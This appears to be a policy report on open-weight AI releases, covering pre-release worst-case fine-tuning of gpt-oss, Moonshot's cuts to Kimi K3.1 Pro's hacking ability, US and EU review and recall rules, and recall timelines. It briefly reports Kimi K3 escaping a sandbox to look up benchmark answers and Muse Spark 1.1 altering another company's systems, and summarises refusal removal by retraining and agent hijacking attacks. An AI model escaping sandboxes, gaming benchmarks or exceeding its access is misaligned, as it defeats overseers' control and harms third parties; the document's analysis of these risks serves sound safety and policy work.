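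The sites that host models can also act on their own initiative. Most people find models on a few large sites, so banning withdrawn models there would make copies much harder to find. But copies of WizardLM-2 stayed on Hugging Face for more than two years. The uploader of Mage-Flow offers to take it down if a rights holder asks, but that is a personal promise. A site that wanted to remove every copy would also have to search for altered and repackaged versions under other names. OctoAI, for example, listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

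Hardware is a more effective limit, but only for the largest models, as with Llama 3.1 405B. The biggest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than a home graphics card can hold. The compressed version of the smallest WizardLM-2 on Ollama is a 4.1-gigabyte file, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most of the 615,000 Ollama downloads were presumably of the small model, though Ollama does not separate the count by size. Speech models are small too. AEmotion Studio reports that the Large version of VibeVoice, once compressed, can run in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

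People who could not run the big WizardLM-2 themselves could pay a commercial host to run it. Such hosts are few and easy to identify, so they restore a point of control like the one O'Brien and colleagues saw in cloud companies. If Microsoft's completed test had found a serious danger, the company could have warned the hosts, and most would probably have switched the model off. The same warning would have had less effect on the small version, which people could run at home without a host.

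The effect of a release also fades as the model ages. Hosts have little reason to keep an old model running once newer open models do the same job better, which may be why the last host dropped WizardLM-2 in November 2026. The remaining copies then add less and less to what people can do anyway. This happens slowly, and it helps less with VibeVoice, because a cloned voice good enough to deceive somebody's family today will still be good enough after better models appear.

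## Open models reviewed before their weights were published: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer cannot get back copies of a model once others have downloaded its weights, so it has to do its most important safety work before publishing them. OpenAI retrained a copy of gpt-oss before release to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what an attacker might achieve with it. The Chinese company Moonshot excluded hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then ran the model on its own servers for twelve days before anyone else could download it.

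### Why OpenAI postponed gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was postponing the release to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not say how long this would take. He pointed out that the weights could not be pulled back once they were out. OpenAI published the model in two sizes on 5 August.

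*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment, which OpenAI's own staff ran on the larger gpt-oss model. Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers considered this inadequate because retraining can remove the refusals. They instead asked what gpt-oss could do after a skilled attacker had retrained it, and whether existing models could already do the same. They gave the added risk from gpt-oss more weight than OpenAI had given such risk in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were published.

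The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it lost none of its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and published neither.

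The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to simulate an attacker with a good jailbreak. They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese companies.

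### What the retrained model could do

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Below o3; about level with the three open models; above human experts |
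| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3; clearly above the open models |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar to o3; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3; little better than before retraining |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, as with every model tested |

The biology version improved partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead over other open models, because the researchers did not retrain them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without web access.

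Training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions helped much less, and the improvement on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but a well-funded group could run them when searching open-source code on its own machines.

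Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available, without significantly advancing it. This helped OpenAI decide to publish. Outsiders had a fairly limited role in the review. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the four outside tests with OpenAI, and Wallace and colleagues also thank METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for its feedback. But OpenAI designed the experiment, trained the models and decided what to do about the results.

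The comparison was also partly out of date by the time OpenAI published the model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its four tests don't cover them.

### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November (5 November in some reports). The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, released in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed this further training was steadily making the model better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

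To measure the effect of these cuts, Moonshot also tested a version trained without them. Each task concerned a recently disclosed weakness in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
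| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

On Moonshot's in-house test, the company's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the model still scored 48 percentage points higher than K3, compared with 57 without the cuts, so they removed only about a sixth of the increase, and an attacker would still much prefer K3.1 Pro to K3.

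AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro weaker than hosted models that had been available for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

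The comparison with hosted models is a poor measure of marginal risk, because safeguards on hosted models limit what attackers can do with them. The DeepSeek result supports Moonshot better, because anyone who wanted an open model for hacking could already get one that scored higher than the released version. Without the cuts, Moonshot's model would have scored about five points above DeepSeek's on this test instead of about five points below. By that standard the cuts achieved their purpose, even though the model's remaining ability was high.

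### What a hosted period can reveal

Hosting a model before publishing its weights is a kind of staged release that lets the developer change the safeguards or cancel publication if it discovers a problem. If Microsoft had hosted VibeVoice first, for example, it might have learned how people would misuse the model while it still had the only copy.

Twelve days can also produce a lot of evidence about how useful a model is. By 5 November, the ranking service Agent Arena had used more than 17,500 real sessions to rate K3.1 Pro, according to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Agent Arena counted signals such as praise, complaints and failed commands. But OpenAI found with GPT-4o that satisfied users are weak evidence that a model is safe. A careful attacker may also wait for the download, because the provider can record every request during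 the hosted period.

Outsiders can assess a model between its launch and the publication of its weights, as they did with Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced it jointly with CAISI, the US body that had tested Anthropic's safeguards in June.

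K3 did better than an earlier Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, but was well behind the strongest hosted models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 failed all 41 tasks involving V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models, with their providers' safeguards switched off, succeeded on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later published the weights.

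The agencies had to leave out some tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, which made their overall estimate less certain. Import AI (2026) reported that AISI also planned to wait until the weights were public to compare K3 with hosted models in its usual way, so that part of the review could not inform the decision to publish them. In August, after the planned publication date, K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

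In August 2026, another Chinese company, Z.ai, warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Paying customers could use the hosted model in the meantime.

Moonshot AI seems to have treated K3.1 Pro's twelve-day hosted period as an ordinary stage of the launch. It had made its cuts before the period began. On launch day, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights "by Nov 4", and it met that date. No outside safety tests from that period seem to have been published, although evaluators may have worked privately. A hosted period works as a safety review only if somebody is looking for serious problems and the developer is willing to miss its deadline when they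 find one.

### Which safeguards remain in a copy

Some protections remain in every downloaded copy of a model, but users can leave others out. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) offers the most useful comparison. It ranks filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access as the two most important measures. The ranking reflects the judgement of AISI's technical staff, and AISI helped carry out the filtering research it cites.

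| Measure | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | The gap in the model's knowledge remains, but an attacker can try to fill it |
| Training the model to refuse | An attacker can undo it in minutes with a few dozen examples |
| Supplying a safety classifier with the model | Users can leave it out, though it still helps honest developers |
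| Marking the weights or outputs so that others can trace them | Skilled users can remove the marks, but many people will not try |
| Auditing with full access | It offers no protection afterwards, but can show beforehand what attackers could do |

In a full-access audit, the testers have the weights and can retrain the model, as OpenAI's researchers did. Testers who can only send requests to a hosted model learn how it behaves with its present safeguards. They can find many jailbreaks, but they cannot learn what the model could do after further training. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts does not show this either, because it measures the model as released. An audit would have to test how much it would cost an attacker to restore the nine and a half lost points.

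Filtering harmful data out of a model's training set leaves less for an attacker to recover. AISI reports that, in its research with Oxford University and the research group EleutherAI, this filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training. It had little effect on the model's other abilities.

OpenAI had less encouraging results from limiting biology data. It filtered dangerous biological material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers saw one possible benefit in this result, since an attacker might gain little by putting the missing data back.

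These results do not necessarily conflict. A model trained on half as many biology texts can still learn most of what they contain, because the texts overlap. Removing a dangerous subject entirely is a much stronger step. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because finding a weakness in a program depends largely on understanding how programs work. Moonshot could not remove that understanding without ruining the model for ordinary coding, which may be why its cuts had only a modest effect.

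### How a passed review goes out of date

Wallace and colleagues measured what gpt-oss could do with the methods available in 2025. Most of its failures on the hacking tests came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches. Better software around the model can reduce such mistakes, for instance by dividing the work among several copies. The researchers acknowledged that their software was fairly simple and that other teams had done better with more elaborate setups. People who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can add any tool invented since, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what it can do.

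The researchers tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, including more attempts at each step and training on successful solutions. None added more than four percentage points. This is some evidence against a quick improvement, but methods they didn't try might work better.

Kimi K3 improved much more. It solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and about three months after its launch a further-trained version without the cuts solved nine-tenths. A review that passed K3 in July because of its modest hacking scores would not have accounted for how much further training could raise them. The original K3 weights are public, so another organisation could try similar training without the cuts. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 likewise uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2,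 and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training.

Few attackers could repeat what Moonshot did. The company used far more computing power than it originally had for K3's further training, rebuilt much of its training system and changed part of the model's design. Storing the weights of K3.1 Pro takes about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far beyond a home computer. A government or a large criminal group could overcome these obstacles more easily than an individual.

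Models also differ in how much they can still improve. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on tasks that require tools and many steps, and the researchers thought this was why training it on hacking added so little. Moonshot evidently had much more left to gain from K3. A reviewer can estimate the remaining room for improvement by retraining the model, but the estimate depends on the reviewer's budget and methods. A wide margin between the model's measured ability and the level that would rule out publication therefore makes sense.

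Filtering can also lose some of its value as models get better at searching and at understanding what they find. A model that never learned a dangerous fact may be able to look it up, and OpenAI had found in earlier work that web access substantially improves results on biology tests.

As with WizardLM-2, an old model matters less once better ones are available. K3 could become more dangerous than its reviewers expected without adding much to the existing risk. The same reasoning can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. Moonshot's standard allows this, because the frontier of hacking ability keeps rising as companies release stronger hosted models. AISI found that recent open models were only four to seven months behind hosted ones in hacking ability, according to Import AI, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

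Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own approach and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They warned that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at the same pace. They thought safe publication would then probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent users from retraining a model for dangerous tasks. When AISI reviewed the available methods in 2025, users could still undo them within minutes.

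## What American and European rules say about recall and open weights

OpenAI and Moonshot decided for themselves how much to check before they published their weights. Regulation could make some of those checks mandatory. The US government's review programme reportedly leaves out open-weight models, even though their release cannot be undone. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks before release, whether the model is hosted or open.

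### The American review programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, possibly well before the public launch.

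The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. It also bars using this part of the order to require a licence for publishing models. It does not mention open weights or distinguish between reversible and irreversible releases.

Officials settled the details of the framework in early August. They ask for tests only of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Chinese models seem to fall outside the framework too, since it applies only to American developers.

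The programme is formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI could have withdrawn this hosted model at any time, yet under the August framework an American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model without any government review.

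This gap matters less while the strongest models are hosted. But open models have trailed them by only a few months in hacking ability, so a model the government would have reviewed in spring may have an unreviewed open equivalent by autumn.

The exemption could have changed since August without anyone outside the programme knowing, though there is no public sign that officials now include open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it was still secret. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, said it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

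### The case for leaving open models out

The exemption followed a lobbying campaign. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower cost, and the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). They mainly argued that open models increase competition because companies can adapt them and run them where they like.

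This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against testing. MacCarthy (2026) agrees in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should go through the same risk reviews as closed ones. The programme already protects small developers by covering only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Few companies can build such a model, and those that can have the resources for a month of tests.

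Government testers could remove an open model's safeguards before the weights are public, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a bad result could persuade the developer to host the model instead. This answers another argument, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through distillation or further training. His point is true but not very convincing, because a provider can monitor further training on its own servers and stop it.

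MacCarthy's strongest example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. An outside testing company set up a hacking test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta made the model public through its API on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy points out, releasing the weights is a poor reason to test the new version less.

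Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, competes with those models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His statement does not settle what should happen to a model that does have such capabilities.

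### Earlier American approaches

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the advice on open weights that President Biden had requested. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of hosted models and other existing technology.

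If the government waits for evidence about a particular open model, thousands of people may have copied the model before the evidence arrives. The government can act in time only if it learns from something released earlier, such as a hosted model with similar abilities. The NTIA's advice therefore depends on the kind of testing the present programme does, and on somebody applying the results to open models.

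In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from starting to train certain AI models until they had the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Developers of open models had objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's final version therefore limited a full shutdown to the model's training and to the copies and altered versions that the developer controlled. A company could have published its weights and still complied, even though it could no longer have shut down most copies.

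SB 1047 dealt with those copies mainly through checks before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The assessment also had to cover altered versions, which would have made it harder to approve a model whose safeguards users could easily remove. The bill also required companies renting out very large amounts of computing power to be able to cut off customers using it to train or run models.

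Newsom objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. California's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no shutdown requirement. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the day of release. The law applies to open-weight models but sets no waiting period before their release.

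### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system in their work, which excludes private users at home.

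These definitions resemble the usual rules for faulty products. A manufacturer can withdraw a toaster by telling shops to stop selling it and recall it by asking customers to return it. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so an attempt may count as a recall even if many copies remain.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not define withdrawal or recall separately for models. Presumably its definitions for AI systems apply, but it is unclear what recalling a downloaded file would involve.

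Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that commitment binding. This gives the Commission more choices than the US government appeared to have in June, when Lutnick's letter led to a complete shutdown.

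Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The EU AI Act requires less of providers of some open models than of providers of hosted ones. A provider that publishes its model's weights and other key information under a free and open licence need not prepare certain technical documents. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, however they release them. The Act does not require a longer review for open weights, which cannot be recalled once published.

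### What the Code of Practice allows to come later

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must meet the same legal duties in another way.

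A company that follows the code has to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it later finds them unacceptable, it must consider steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The code requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training, to a degree that suits how the company releases the model. A safety classifier alone would therefore not be enough for published weights. Testers are also supposed to match the effort and skill of realistic attackers. For an open model, this suggests that they should retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

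The company must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and its risks. The report is normally due by release, but the code allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the company provides an interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The assessment itself must still be finished on time.

A three-week delay is a small risk for a hosted model, but it could make the full report useless as a check on an open release, because users may already have copied the weights, as they did with WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice. The code sets no earlier deadline for open weights. Even a report that arrives on release day gives the AI Office no time to object before the release, unless the company has already shared its results.

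### What an order against published weights could achieve

If the Commission, or an American authority with a similar power, ordered a developer to withdraw a model whose weights were already published, the effect would depend on who held each copy.

| Where the copy is | What the authority could achieve | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's pages and servers | The developer ends downloads and hosted access | No official supply |
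| Sites that share models | The site removes copies, voluntarily or under a separate order | Renamed, altered or repackaged copies |
| Commercial hosts and cloud companies | Hosts stop selling access to the model | Customers who run it privately on rented machines |
| Products built on the model | Companies under the authority's control replace the model | Products sold from elsewhere |
| Private computers | Users who hear a warning may delete it | Most copies, especially those that people want for misuse |

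MacCarthy argues that an American ban on a dangerous model could reach sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He says this would take the model out of ordinary use and make it harder to find. Tony Peng, an AI journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

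Both are partly right. Ollama and several commercial hosts kept supplying WizardLM-2 long after Microsoft withdrew it. An order covering those companies could have prevented much of this later use, but it would have done far less to stop someone who had saved the weights on the first day and wanted to misuse them.

Jurisdiction also limits recalls. The EU can keep a foreign developer's model off its market but cannot make people elsewhere delete it. MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow dangers, such as biological weapons, and wants safety reviews to be a condition of selling models in America. In July, Anthropic proposed acting earlier, by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation. These measures might make it harder to build dangerous models beyond the reach of US law, but they would not affect weights that are already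 public.

Export controls, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, are poorly suited to published weights because American export rules generally exclude software that its owner has already made available to everyone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right points.

American courts might also treat weights as speech, and the First Amendment makes it particularly hard for the government to block speech before it is published. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal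 government little room to regulate open-weight models. A restriction before publication can prevent the most harm but may also be the hardest to defend in court.

### Proposals to let a government block a release

The most detailed current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

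The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a separate step from hosting the model. It lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided that the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company already hosting a model would then have to publish a new report, including the results of its risk assessments, before or when it released the weights. But since the company could publish both together, outsiders would have no guaranteed time to read the report while it could still affect the decision.

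The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would also need a government-licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work. The outside reports would be due at least every six months, regardless of release dates. The Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment at any time, and the bill mentions doing so after a substantial modification. An assessment requested after open weights are released would come too late to stop copying, so the department would need to request it when the developer announced its plans.

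The bill's power to block a release is more useful here. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present or impending danger that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The order could apply to particular "means or channels of access", so the secretary could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights while letting it keep hosting the model. This would prevent the irreversible part of the release and disrupt users much less than suspending the model entirely.

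According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. Without a renewal, consecutive orders could hold back a publication for about four and a half months. The developer could challenge them at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then in court, a procedure Anthropic did not have in June.

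An order would have much less effect once the weights were public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. That might include a site that distributed the weights for the developer, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded them earlier and acted alone. An order would normally cover altered versions of the model too, but only for the people it binds.

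The bill also measures danger differently than the companies do. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer apparently could not defend a release by showing that a rival's open model gives the same answers. This would help prevent the long series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

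Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a Senate bill that treats open weights more simply. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment. It counts an open-source release as deployment, so developers could not avoid the programme by giving a model away. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. This bill comes closest to requiring a review before an irreversible release, although it treats reversible releases the same way.

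The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the idea behind SB 1047's shutdown clause. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). This is reasonable for a hosted model. For published weights, lawmakers would have to either exempt copies that the developer does not control, as California did, or in effect forbid publication.

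Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In November, the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI development.

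The first of these builds on Anthropic's earlier support for assessing "commercially released models". A law using that phrase would need to make clear that it covers weights a company gives away. The evaluators inside companies and the speed limit would also matter for open models, because both can take effect during development, when the developer has the only copy and neither it nor the government needs to have decided whether anyone else will get one.

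## How much harm a review completed after release can still prevent

Withdrawing a model, whether under an order or by choice, can prevent only future harm, and only from copies that somebody can switch off. JPMorgan and the AI companies differed widely in how fast they found a problem, how fast they acted and how much they still controlled by then.

| Case | From release to discovery | From discovery to action | What the company restored or changed | What remained |
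|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model (2012) | About 11 weeks, when a colleague found a data fault | Nearly 4 weeks | The old model and better risk figures | Positions that went on losing money |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | 3 days | Hours for the system prompt; 2 days for the full rollback | The March version | That version's own flattery, and the effects of bad advice |
| Grok's image editing (2025–26) | 5 days at most | 5 days for the first limit, 11 for the second | Limits on the public account | Saved pictures and private use |
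| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | 2 days at most | 1 day | Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier | Similar help from other models |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Hours (a missed test, not a known flaw) | Hours | Nothing | Copies that people still downloaded in 2026 |
| VibeVoice (2025) | Within about 10 days | Within the same 10 days | A later model without the part needed to clone voices | Copies of the weights and code |
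| Gemma (2025) | Unclear | By early November | Google closed access on one website | The API and copies in other companies' apps |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Before release | Before release | Moonshot cut hacking material from the training | Most of the gain in hacking ability |

The results depended on more than speed. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours but recovered none of the copies already downloaded. JPMorgan was the slowest to act, although it ran the only copy of its model.

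### How long discovery and repair take

No published study seems to have measured how quickly developers find and fix harmful behaviour across many released AI models. The closest evidence is about AI medical devices and security flaws.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. An FDA "recall" can be a repair or a software update as well as a removal. The typical delay is probably longer, because many devices were too new for slow problems to have been discovered.

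Recalls can also take a long time to complete. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls of 60 devices. While 43% of the recalls began within a year of clearance, 59% were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 open for more than three years.

Both studies link recalls to missing validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. After adjusting for some other differences, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without clinical validation. Ren and colleagues' adjusted estimates are in the same direction but much less certain. Recalls also reflect only the flaws that somebody found, so a device that nobody monitors can look safe.

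Providers of hosted AI can fix a security flaw much faster. In 2025, testers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. A different flaw let attackers set up a hidden agent that received instructions by email. OpenAI learned of it on 4 June and fixed it by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek.

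Those are single cases at one company. A broader test came in June 2025, when researchers told 28 providers that an eavesdropper could guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data. *Whisper Leak* (2025) records that OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several had still not replied by November. All of them could have changed their own servers, so their responses differed mostly because their priorities did.

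Repairs take longer in the software around models, which many separate teams maintain. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied programs that connect models to outside tools. Their maintainers took an average of 37 days to fix a publicly reported flaw, and unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Discovery can take far longer than repair. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that, in software packages used in language-model projects, a median of 56 months passed between the introduction of a flaw and its disclosure. When developers fixed a flaw after disclosure, they took a median of 25 days.

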